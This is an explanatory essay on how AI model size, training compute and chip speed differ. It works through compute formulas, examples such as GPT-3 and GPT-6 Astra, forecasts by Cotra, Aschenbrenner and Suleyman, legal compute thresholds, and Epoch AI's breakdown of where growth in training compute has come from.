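# What "more powerful" means for AI models: model size, training compute and faster hardware

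## Model size, training compute and chip speed are different quantities

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers have improved these models partly by inventing better methods and partly by scaling, which means building bigger models and training them on more text with more computation. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) attributes much of the recent improvement to scaling.

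A claim that some future model will be "a thousand times more powerful" is ambiguous, because the number could refer to the model's size, the computation used to train it, the speed of the chips or its results on tests. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, found no official definition of "large" and listed the number of parameters, memory, computation and money as things people may mean by it. These quantities often rise together, which is probably why people talk about them as if they were the same. Two short formulas are enough to distinguish them.

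### Parameters, tokens and loss

A parameter is a number inside the model that training adjusts, and a model's size is how many parameters it has. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion, and Our World in Data estimates that they take up roughly 700 gigabytes on a disk. Companies still lead with this number. When the Chinese AI service Kimi introduced its K3 model in July 2026, the announcement opened with the model's size, 2.8 trillion parameters. You can't tell from that figure alone how much computation the training took or how well the model works.

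Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three English words make up about four tokens. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a present-day model processes trillions of tokens and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the parameters slightly to give the actual next token a higher probability.

The pretraining loss is the model's average error over all these predictions, where the error on each is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.1. Its perplexity, which is the same measure on another scale, would be 8. Lower is better on both. Loss measures the result of training, while the numbers of parameters and training tokens describe what went into it,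 so a claim about a model's loss is separate from a claim about its size or the amount of its training data.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions or work through hard problems. Developers add those abilities in post-training. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well.

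A model's size can mean its total number of parameters or the number it uses for each token. The two are equal in a dense model, where every parameter helps process every token. Many newer models are sparse and use only some of their parameters for each token. The usual sparse design is the mixture of experts, in which a small router picks a few blocks of parameters (the "experts") for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives Mixtral 8x7B as an example. It stores 47 billion parameters, but its router picks two of eight experts, so only 13 billion are active for any one token. (Those totals imply about 5.7 billion parameters in each expert and a little under 2 billion that every token uses.) Mixtral therefore needs the same computation per token as a dense 13-billion-parameter model, but it has to keep all 47 billion in memory because the next token may go to different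 experts. Its sparsity, which is total parameters divided by active parameters, is about 3.6x.

### FLOP and FLOP/s

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication or an addition. FLOP counts measure an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. The difference is like that between distance and speed, but it is easy to confuse the two because writers use "flops" for both. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, also reports its totals in petaflop/s-days. Like a kilowatt-hour, this unit multiplies a rate by a length of time. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

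Training compute is the total FLOP used in a model's final training run. The usual figure excludes failed runs and small trial experiments. Inference compute is the FLOP the finished model uses each time it runs, including any long reasoning before the answer.

Quoted chip speeds are theoretical peaks, and they depend on the number format. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) reports that moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers typically doubles the peak, so two accurate speeds quoted for the same chip can differ by a factor of two.

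### Two ways to count training compute

There is a formula that starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. Learning from it requires a backward pass through the model to work out how each parameter contributed to the error. That pass takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter, 2 to carry the error signal back through the layers and 2 to compute the adjustment to the parameter.

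The formula leaves out attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the earlier ones, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. For models like GPT-3, attention is typically under 10% of the total. Erben and colleagues found that for a newer model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count. Reinforcement learning needs a different multiplier because the model must generate attempts before learning from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 8 FLOP per parameter for each token in those attempts, or 10 when the method also runs them through a reference copy of the model.

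The other formula starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that the training run achieves. It never gets near 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a large database of AI models, puts the typical range for big training runs at 30–50% in its method notes, *Estimation*.

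GPT-3's training compute can be calculated with both formulas. The model has 174.6 billion parameters, all active, and it trained on 300 billion tokens. Six times the product is 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) lists 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips running for 14.8 days, each averaging 24.6 trillion FLOP/s against a peak of 125 trillion, a utilisation of about 20%. Multiplying chips, time and average speed also gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. This match is weak evidence that the methods agree, because OpenAI supplied both the total and the measured speed, and the 14.8 days may have been calculated from them. Erben and colleagues provide a better test by comparing 23 pairs of estimates, in which the two methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act let companies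 use either method as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

For closed models, outsiders often know neither set of inputs. Epoch AI bases its training compute estimate for GPT-4 on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. It classes the estimate as "speculative", meaning it could be too high or too low by a factor of about 30.

The model formula gives training compute in terms of parameters and tokens, and the hardware formula gives the same quantity in terms of the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. If chips become ten times faster while the parameters and tokens stay the same, training compute doesn't change, so the run takes a tenth of the time or needs a tenth of the chips. Training compute rises only if someone chooses to use more parameters or more tokens.

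### Models of very different size can take the same compute

The model formula does not fix how a given amount of computation is divided between parameters and tokens, and developers have divided it in very different ways. The table compares GPT-3 with three newer open models. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calculated the training compute of those three models with the same formula.

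| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

Qwen3-1.7B has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters but took slightly more computation to train, because it processed 120 times as many tokens. Trinity Large has fifty times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B but took less computation to train. Using Trinity's 400 billion total parameters in the formula, instead of its 13 billion active ones, would overstate its training compute about thirtyfold. So "ten times bigger" does not imply "ten times the compute", or the reverse.

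Neither formula accounts for the quality of the method. A developer with cleaner data or a better training recipe can reach the same loss with less computation, so the raw FLOP count will understate how capable its model is. Researchers adjust for this by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods since a chosen date. If methods improved threefold after 2023, so that a third of the computation now reaches the same result, then a run of 10²⁵ FLOP today counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 terms. This extra factor comes from research, not directly from the chips, and it has to be estimated, whereas FLOP can at least in principle be counted.

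### GPT-3 on a newer machine

Epoch AI gives an example in which only the speed changes. GPT-3's training run took two weeks in 2020. The same run would take under two hours on Colossus, the supercomputer that Elon Musk's company xAI runs in Memphis.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, at 200,000 chips and a peak of 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. This is 160 times the 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s peak of GPT-3's cluster. At the original run's 20% utilisation, training GPT-3 on Colossus would take about 2.2 hours, slightly over Epoch's figure. At the now typical 30–50%, it would take between 50 and 90 minutes. Epoch's figure is therefore reasonable as a thought experiment about capacity, but in practice a job this small might not spread well over 200,000 chips, because each would get a tiny share of the work and spend much of its time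 exchanging results.

Most of the speed-up comes from having more chips. Colossus has twenty times as many as the GPT-3 cluster, and each is about eight times as fast. On 10,000 of the newer chips, at the old utilisation, the run would take just under two days. Claims that hardware has become many times faster can refer to a single chip or a whole cluster, so it is worth checking which is meant.

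Training GPT-3 in two hours instead of two weeks would give its developers the model sooner but would not make it better. It would still have 175 billion parameters, be trained on the same 300 billion tokens, and make mistakes at about the same rate.

To get a better model, they must use the time they saved. They could keep Colossus running for the full 14.8 days, which at the original utilisation would yield about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train a model with ten times GPT-3's parameters on sixteen times as many tokens. They could keep the model the same size and train it on even more tokens. They could run 160 experiments at GPT-3's scale, each with a different recipe, and keep the best one. Or they could train nothing new and let the existing model reason for longer before it answers. These options all use the same machine for the same two weeks, but there is no reason to expect them to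 produce the same improvement.

### How faster hardware can still lead to a more capable model

Hardware matters a great deal, then, but always by way of some other change. There are three main routes.

Cheaper computation allows a larger training run for the same money. The relevant measure is speed per dollar, which doubles roughly every two and a half years, according to Our World in Data. If a chip is twice as fast but costs twice as much to buy and run, the same budget buys no more training compute. If it costs only a little more, the same budget buys nearly twice as much, and the developer can use the extra compute for more parameters or more training tokens.

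Better chips can also make a larger model practical to serve, meaning to run for customers at a tolerable speed and price. A developer may be able to afford to train a huge model but have no practical way to offer it. Lohn noted in 2023 that bigger models cost more to run, can be slower and often do not fit on a single chip. GPT-3's parameters take up 700 gigabytes at four bytes each, so holding them requires nine Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or five chips at two bytes per parameter. More memory or faster data transfer between memory and processor would help in this case, but a higher FLOP/s rating might not.

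The remaining route is more reasoning in the same time. Writing a token requires only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. If a system runs a given model ten times faster, a user willing to wait one minute can get ten times as many tokens of reasoning, either as one long line of thought or as several attempts from which the system picks the best. The answers may improve even though the parameters and the training compute are unchanged.

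These routes use the same hardware, so a developer cannot fully pursue all of them at once. A company that uses a tenfold speed-up to serve a model with ten times the active parameters has roughly none of that speed-up left for longer reasoning.

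## How companies, forecasters and laws put a number on "more powerful"

Public claims about future AI models usually include a single number, and readers have to work out what it measures. The two formulas for training compute help them do this, or at least see which inputs the speaker left out.

### A GPT generation as a factor of 100

OpenAI's version numbers were once a rough guide to training compute. According to a note to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), each whole-number generation of GPT conventionally used around 100 times the training compute of the one before. GPT-3 and GPT-4 roughly fit this pattern. OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips ran for 90 to 100 days. An A100 is rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, so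 at 30–50% utilisation the run would have used between 1.8 and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 60 to 110 times GPT-3's total.

The convention leaves open how a developer divides the extra compute. A hundredfold increase could all go into training tokens, leaving the model's size unchanged, or it could be split between ten times the active parameters and ten times the tokens. Training for longer on the same hardware would be impractical, because GPT-4's cluster would need about 26 years to do 100 times as much work. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that Nvidia's H100 chip is about three times as good as the A100. On that basis, a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would occupy about 800,000 H100s for months. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 chips in total.

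GPT-5 broke the pattern of rising training compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained it with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, because the company concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A "generation" has never been a fixed increase in compute. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said that reliable AI agents would take two more generations and up to 100 times more computing power, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed*. That is an average increase of at most ten times per generation.

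### Suleyman's thousandfold increase

Suleyman has since forecast a much larger increase. In *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, an essay dated 8 April 2026, Suleyman (2026) predicted "another 1000x increase in effective compute" by the end of 2028. This forecast is about computation and does not mean that models will have a thousand times the parameters or give answers that are a thousand times better by any measure.

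It is also unclear whether he uses "effective compute" in its usual sense, which includes the gain from better methods. He explains it in passing as the number of calculations a computer can run during a training job, which is just the chips' rated speed reduced by the time they spend waiting for data. The two meanings lead to very different forecasts.

Suleyman says that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. Over the 33 months between the essay and the end of 2028, that alone would multiply effective compute by about 17. Under the usual meaning of "effective compute", a thousandfold increase would therefore require physical training compute to grow only about 60-fold, or 4.4 times a year. According to Epoch AI, the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so this would roughly continue the trend. Under Suleyman's own explanation,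 physical training compute would have to grow the full thousandfold, or nearly 13 times a year.

Suleyman puts the largest models of 2025 at over 10²⁶ FLOP. A 60-fold increase from there gives 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a thousandfold increase gives 10²⁹. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin to have the capacity for over 225 GPT-4-scale runs each month by the end of 2027. If a single training run could use the whole site, it would reach 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about six weeks but would take almost two years to reach 10²⁹. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025) projects runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 rather than 2028. Suleyman's forecast is much easier to believe if it includes better methods, and he probably meant it that way, since he lists algorithmic progress among the trends that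 compound.

If a 60-fold increase in training compute were split equally between active parameters and training tokens, each would grow about eightfold. With a thousandfold increase, each would grow about 32-fold.

Even the person making a claim can confuse training compute with training data. Mustafa Suleyman writes in his essay that training compute for frontier models has grown a trillionfold since 2010. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Technology Magazine's *Mustafa Suleyman*, he says the same of training data. The claim about data can't be right, because today's models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which would mean that the models of 2010 trained on a few dozen.

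### Counting chips: GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that OpenAI had trained its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips in "NVLink72" racks, with "400K GPUs coming online next". (A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI training.) The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) pointed out that the post could be read as meaning 100,000 racks of 72 GPUs each, or 7.2 million GPUs. The figure counts GPUs, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that this was the company's first run on more than 100,000 of them. It may not include post-training, because Aidan Clark, also of OpenAI, used the word "pre-trained" in a remark quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler.

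The number of chips is one of four inputs to the hardware formula, and OpenAI has not disclosed the other three. Suleyman gives the speed of a Blackwell B200 as 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. If Astra's pretraining lasted 100 days, about as long as GPT-4's, at 30–50% utilisation, 100,000 B200s would have performed between 6 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, or roughly 30 to 50 times GPT-4's training compute. A longer run or a less precise number format could make the total a few times larger. But under the old convention, a model two generations after GPT-4 would have 10,000 times its training compute, which would take the same cluster about 70 years. Astra has the GPT-6 name and may well have the ability expected of a GPT-6, but it almost certainly did not use the training compute that the old convention implies.

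Astra's size is even harder to infer from the chip count, and Brockman declined to give it. A run of 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP could train a model with one trillion active parameters on about 120 trillion tokens, or one with three trillion active parameters on about 40 trillion tokens.

Huang did not say when the next 400,000 GPUs would arrive or whether OpenAI would use them for training. If they join the first 100,000 and are equally fast, the combined cluster could repeat Astra's pretraining in a fifth of the time. Over the original period, it could do five times as much computation, enough to train a model with a little over twice the active parameters on a little over twice the tokens. If OpenAI used the new chips to serve customers instead, they would not increase the size of a training run. Huang has an obvious reason to measure progress in chips, since the 400,000 GPUs are future sales for Nvidia,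 which according to The Next Web invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI called Astra its largest training run yet. But OpenAI's own announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mainly presented the model's power as test results, including a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Test results are closer to what users care about, but they can also vary with the software the model runs in. ARC Prize, the foundation behind that test, reported that Astra scored 99.9% inside OpenAI's own software and 62.7% inside the foundation's standard software, with the same parameters and training compute both times.

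### Counting parameters: Grok 5

Elon Musk told an investment conference in November 2025 that Grok 5, the next major model from his company xAI, would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* quotes his promise that it would be the smartest AI in the world "by a significant margin".

Going from 3 to 6 trillion total parameters doubles the memory the model needs if the number format stays the same. Training compute would double if xAI kept the sparsity and the number of training tokens constant. If it kept the sparsity constant but doubled the tokens, compute would quadruple. If the number of active parameters per token and the number of training tokens both stayed the same, compute would stay about the same. Musk's figures don't show which of these applies, so they aren't enough to estimate training compute or training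 time.

A year later Grok 5 had still not come out. The Chinese news article *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Musk said in April 2026 that the company was training models of 6 and 10 trillion parameters, but did not say which would become Grok 5. He has since pointed to two other sources of improvement that a parameter count would not reflect, 25 years of SpaceX engineering data and a complete rewrite of the training software.

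### Cotra's forecast and the input that failed

Forecasters have to be more explicit than executives, because their models need a value for every input. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a long report, known as Bio Anchors, on when AI might transform the world economy. She first estimated how much training compute such an AI would require with the methods of 2020, using several comparisons with biology. One was the computation in a human brain. Another was all the computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history. She then projected when a developer could afford that much:

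effective compute = (spending ÷ price per FLOP) × gain from algorithmic progress

Her central estimate was around 2050. In a February 2026 review on *Astral Codex Ten*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared her inputs and those of a later model by Tom Davidson with subsequent measurements. The table gives the yearly growth factors. The forecast figure for physical compute comes from dividing the other two figures in that column.

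| | Expected growth per year | Measured growth per year | Gap after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | about 2.8x | 3.6x | about 4x |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x | 3.0x | about 65x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x | about 230x |

Cotra forecast spending and the price of compute well, so she more or less anticipated the boom in data centers. Almost all of her error came from algorithmic progress. Part of the remaining error arose because she didn't account for training runs getting longer.

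Cotra's main evidence on that input was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, halved about every 16 months. She thought that progress on a narrow, well-defined test would probably overstate progress towards transformative AI, so she assumed a slower pace. Growth of 1.3x a year halves the compute needed roughly every 32 months, while growth of 3.0x halves it in under eight. Alexander argues that she should have assumed a faster pace instead, because matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings, whereas the hardest current tasks leave more room to improve. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

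The biological comparisons turned out to matter less, although they attracted most of the criticism when the report came out. The extreme ones roughly cancelled out, and Alexander says keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. Putting the measured growth rates into Davidson's model moves its forecast for human-level AI to 2030. That date depends on the 3.0x figure, and estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely.

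Alexander explains the table's bottom row by writing that each year "you can train an AI 10.7x better than the last year". The number means that a developer can do the equivalent of 10.7 times as much training, but it doesn't measure how much better the resulting model will be. The same mistake makes the company claims hard to interpret.

### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized a similar count in June 2024 with his long essay *Situational Awareness*. He counted in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so that he could add the contributions instead of multiplying them. From GPT-4 to the end of 2027, he expected two to three orders of magnitude from physical compute and one to three from better algorithms. His best guess for the total was about five, a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute. He compared this to the jump from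 GPT-2 to GPT-4 and argued that it could produce AI able to do the work of an AI researcher. His total excluded further gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as teaching a model to reason at length or use a computer.

The physical part of this forecast is the easiest to check. If the rough estimate of 30 to 50 times GPT-4's compute is right for Astra, then by September 2026 OpenAI had covered about one and a half of his two to three orders of magnitude, with 15 months left. Nobody can measure the algorithmic part as directly. The total also excludes unhobbling, so a model could improve far more than the total implies without contradicting the forecast.

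### Linking compute to the length of tasks

Cotra and Aschenbrenner forecast an input and then had to judge what capabilities it would produce. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead links compute to a measured result, the time horizon developed by the research organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with 50% success. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

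The model has two parts. In the first, the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C times an algorithmic multiplier A:

Y = F(A × C)

In the second, better algorithms come from running experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. The authors also assume that training and experiments take constant shares of a developer's research compute. Putting these together gives

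growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

where γ is the percentage increase in time horizon from a 1% increase in training compute with the algorithms held fixed. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

The paper's estimate of γ, about 0.45, can be used to convert the public claims about compute into task lengths. With no improvement in methods, ten times the training compute would make the tasks a model can do about 2.8 times longer, and the 100-fold increase of a traditional GPT generation would make them about eight times longer. Once better algorithms are included, with λ/β at about 0.95, the combined multiplier is close to 0.9, so research compute and the time horizon grow at nearly the same rate, as they did at OpenAI from 2018 to 2025.

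That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because anything else that grew exponentially over those years would fit too. Whitfill and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members differ in training compute but share nearly the same methods. On logarithmic scales, a straight line with a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, and 95% after they corrected for how efficiently each model split its compute between parameters and tokens. But the results flattened somewhat at the top, there were only two families, and they inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks. They don't regard the test as decisive.

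The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, which imply that compute keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. A model that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

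The model's most doubtful assumption is that experiments are limited by compute and never by a shortage of researchers. Accounting for human researchers changes the result only slightly, with halved compute growth cutting time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could have a much larger effect. If they could speed up research without a matching increase in compute, progress would not have to slow when compute growth does and, according to the paper, its model would no longer apply. Axios reports that OpenAI says other models already played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, though supervising a run falls well short of inventing better methods.

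### Training compute as a legal threshold

Lawmakers, unlike forecasters, need a threshold that a company can check before it releases a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It requires developers of such models to publish safety information and report critical incidents.

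The AI Act's preamble justifies this proxy by describing training compute as one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities. Compute is also practical to use because a developer can calculate it from the planned number of parameters and tokens before training begins, while dangerous abilities may only show up in tests of the finished model. Because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold also excludes most small companies and universities.

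A threshold based on parameters would pick out different models than one based on training compute. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, more than twice as many as GPT-3, but its training used about an eighth of the compute set as the EU's threshold.

The main objection to compute thresholds is that the training compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. If algorithmic progress is 3x a year, a developer can match this year's 10²⁶-FLOP model with about 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over two years. That model would fall well below California's threshold. Post-training can have a similar effect. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the reasoning techniques introduced around September 2024 let developers cut pretraining compute tenfold for the same performance. Neither threshold counts the compute a model uses when reasoning at length before it answers a customer.

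Faster and larger clusters allow more models to exceed a fixed compute threshold. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 B200 chips pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 31 hours and 10²⁶ in 13 days. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI lists Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first known model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed threshold can therefore cover a growing number of unremarkable models while missing a few efficient and capable ones.

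Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a model is above a legal threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That whole range is above the EU threshold, but California's threshold falls within it.

Both laws address some of these problems. In the EU, a developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk or change the threshold. California applies its strictest requirements only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a state agency must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year.

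## Where the growth in training compute has come from

Most of the forecasts above depend on training compute continuing to grow at roughly its past rate. Whether it can depends on what has driven the growth so far. By the hardware formula, a developer can make a training run larger only by using more chips, using faster chips, running them for longer or keeping them busier. "Faster hardware" usually means only the second of these.

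### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI measured the trend in each of these inputs using its database of notable AI models. It kept the models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, then dropped any fine-tuned from an earlier model, which left 63. It took the logarithm of each input (the number of chips, the rated speed of each chip and the length of the run) and fitted a straight line to it against release date. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means growth by the same factor every year, and the slope gives the factor.

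The researchers used a bootstrap to check how much the results depended on which models were in the data. They drew a random sample from their list, allowing the same model to appear more than once, and fitted the lines again. They did this 500 times. The table shows the median growth factors and the 10th and 90th percentiles across the samples. The last two columns are calculated from the medians.

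| | Growth per year (median) | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth | Increase over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 40% | 14x |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33% | 8.4x |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27% | 5.6x |
| Training compute | 4.17x | 3.74x to 4.62x | | 1,260x |

The three factors multiply to about 3.6x a year, below the direct estimate of 4.2x. The database lacks some inputs for many models, so each line is based on a slightly different set of models. When Epoch AI multiplied the inputs only for models that had all three, the product grew 4.3x a year, and the difference from the direct estimate was not statistically significant. The gap between 3.6x and 4.2x compounds, so five years at 3.6x gives about 640x, half the figure in the bottom row.

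The fourth input, utilisation, seems to have mattered little. Among the 22 models with an estimate for it, utilisation rose about 1.1x a year, which would account for about 7% of the growth. Epoch left it out of the main results because so few models had estimates.

The breakdown stays fairly similar under different analysis choices. Counting only the five largest models at any time raises the share of growth due to using more chips from 40% to 48%. Chip speeds rise in steps as new generations arrive, and fitting them with steps instead of a smooth line gave nearly the same annual growth.

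The overall growth rate is less certain. A separate Epoch AI analysis also found that training compute has grown 4.2x a year since 2018, with a 90% interval of 3.6x to 4.9x. That result excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used enormous amounts of computation to simulate games. Including them raises the starting point and lowers the later growth to 3.3x a year. The fivefold annual growth mentioned earlier is Epoch AI's estimate for language models alone since 2020.

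### What the shares mean

The inputs multiply, so they have no natural percentage shares. Logarithms solve this by turning the product into a sum:

ln(1.69) + ln(1.53) + ln(1.41) = 0.52 + 0.43 + 0.34 = 1.29

Dividing each term by the total gives shares of roughly 40% for chip numbers, 33% for training time and 27% for speed per chip.

The 27% attributed to faster chips is a share of the growth rate of training compute, not of the amount of compute. If chips had stayed at their original speed while the other inputs grew as they did, compute after five years would have been 82% lower, or 5.6 times smaller, rather than 27% lower.

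At these growth rates, faster chips alone can account for only a small part of a large forecast increase in training compute. Speed per chip, growing 1.41x a year, takes about 20 years to rise a thousandfold, while training compute, growing 4.2x a year, takes about five.

### Faster circuits and shorter numbers

Chips have become faster partly by using less precise arithmetic. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data transfer, so a chip can do more multiplications per second. Each multiplication counts as one FLOP whatever its precision.

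Epoch AI used each chip's rated speed in the number format the developers trained in. Where it didn't know the format, it assumed 16-bit arithmetic on any chip that could benefit from it and 32-bit on the rest. Its figure of 1.41x a year therefore includes both faster circuits and the move to shorter number formats. Counting from 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in speed per chip from 1.4x to 1.6x a year, probably because Nvidia's V100, released in June 2017, made 16-bit training much faster.

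Comparing particular chips can separate the effect of faster hardware from the effect of using number formats with fewer bits. In 16-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's B200 is 7.2 times as fast as the older A100, and switching to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles its speed again. A developer that moved from A100s in 16-bit to B200s in 8-bit would therefore get more than 14 times the speed per chip. On a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of that gain comes from the change in format.

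Using fewer bits per number still shortens training, but the gain is limited. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 allows only two halvings, and rounding errors get harder to control each time. New number formats have also taken three to four years to come into wide use, according to Epoch AI.

### Counting dollars instead of chips

The breakdown above treats the number of chips and their speed as separate causes. In practice a developer has a budget, and better hardware changes how many chips the budget buys. An alternative is to start from the money:

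training compute = spending on the run × FLOP per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that FLOP per dollar has grown about 1.35x a year, with an interval of 1.25x to 1.47x. If training compute grew 4.2x a year, spending on the largest runs must have grown about 3.1x a year. By this estimate, hardware progress accounts for about 21% of the growth and spending for 79%.

Figures for whole clusters point to a similar rate. Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, while the cost of acquiring them doubled every 13 months. Those rates are 2.5x and 1.9x a year, so performance per dollar rose about 1.3x a year.

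The two ways of counting can disagree because chip prices change. Epoch AI lists the A100 at $12,000 and the H100 at $25,000, and counts one H100 as equal to about 3.2 A100s. If a developer replaces 10,000 A100s with 10,000 H100s, the number of chips stays the same, so the chip count attributes the whole 3.2-fold gain to speed. But spending on chips slightly more than doubles, so FLOP per dollar rises only 1.5x.

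It can also make hardware progress look smaller. The same data list Google's TPU v5e, a small and cheap chip, at about $2,700, with a fifth of the computing power of an H100. The price of one H100 buys nine of them, which together do 1.8 times as much. Counted in chips, a developer that switched would have nine times as many, each only a fifth as fast, so all of the gain would seem to come from buying more. Counted in dollars, spending hasn't changed and the gain comes entirely from cheaper computation. (Google designs the chip itself and avoids Nvidia's profit margin, so not all of that saving is technical progress.)

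Neither method accounts for the possibility that better hardware may have caused some of the growth in spending and chip numbers. At 1.35x a year, a dollar buys about 4.5 times as much computation after five years. Without that improvement, the same training runs would have cost 4.5 times as much, and companies might well have decided that they weren't worth it. Some of the growth in chip numbers also depended on better networking, since 100,000 chips are useful for one run only if they can exchange results quickly. Epoch's breakdown counts that hardware progress as more chips. So although the 27% for speed per chip describes that input accurately, it is a poor estimate of how much smaller today's runs would be if hardware had not improved.

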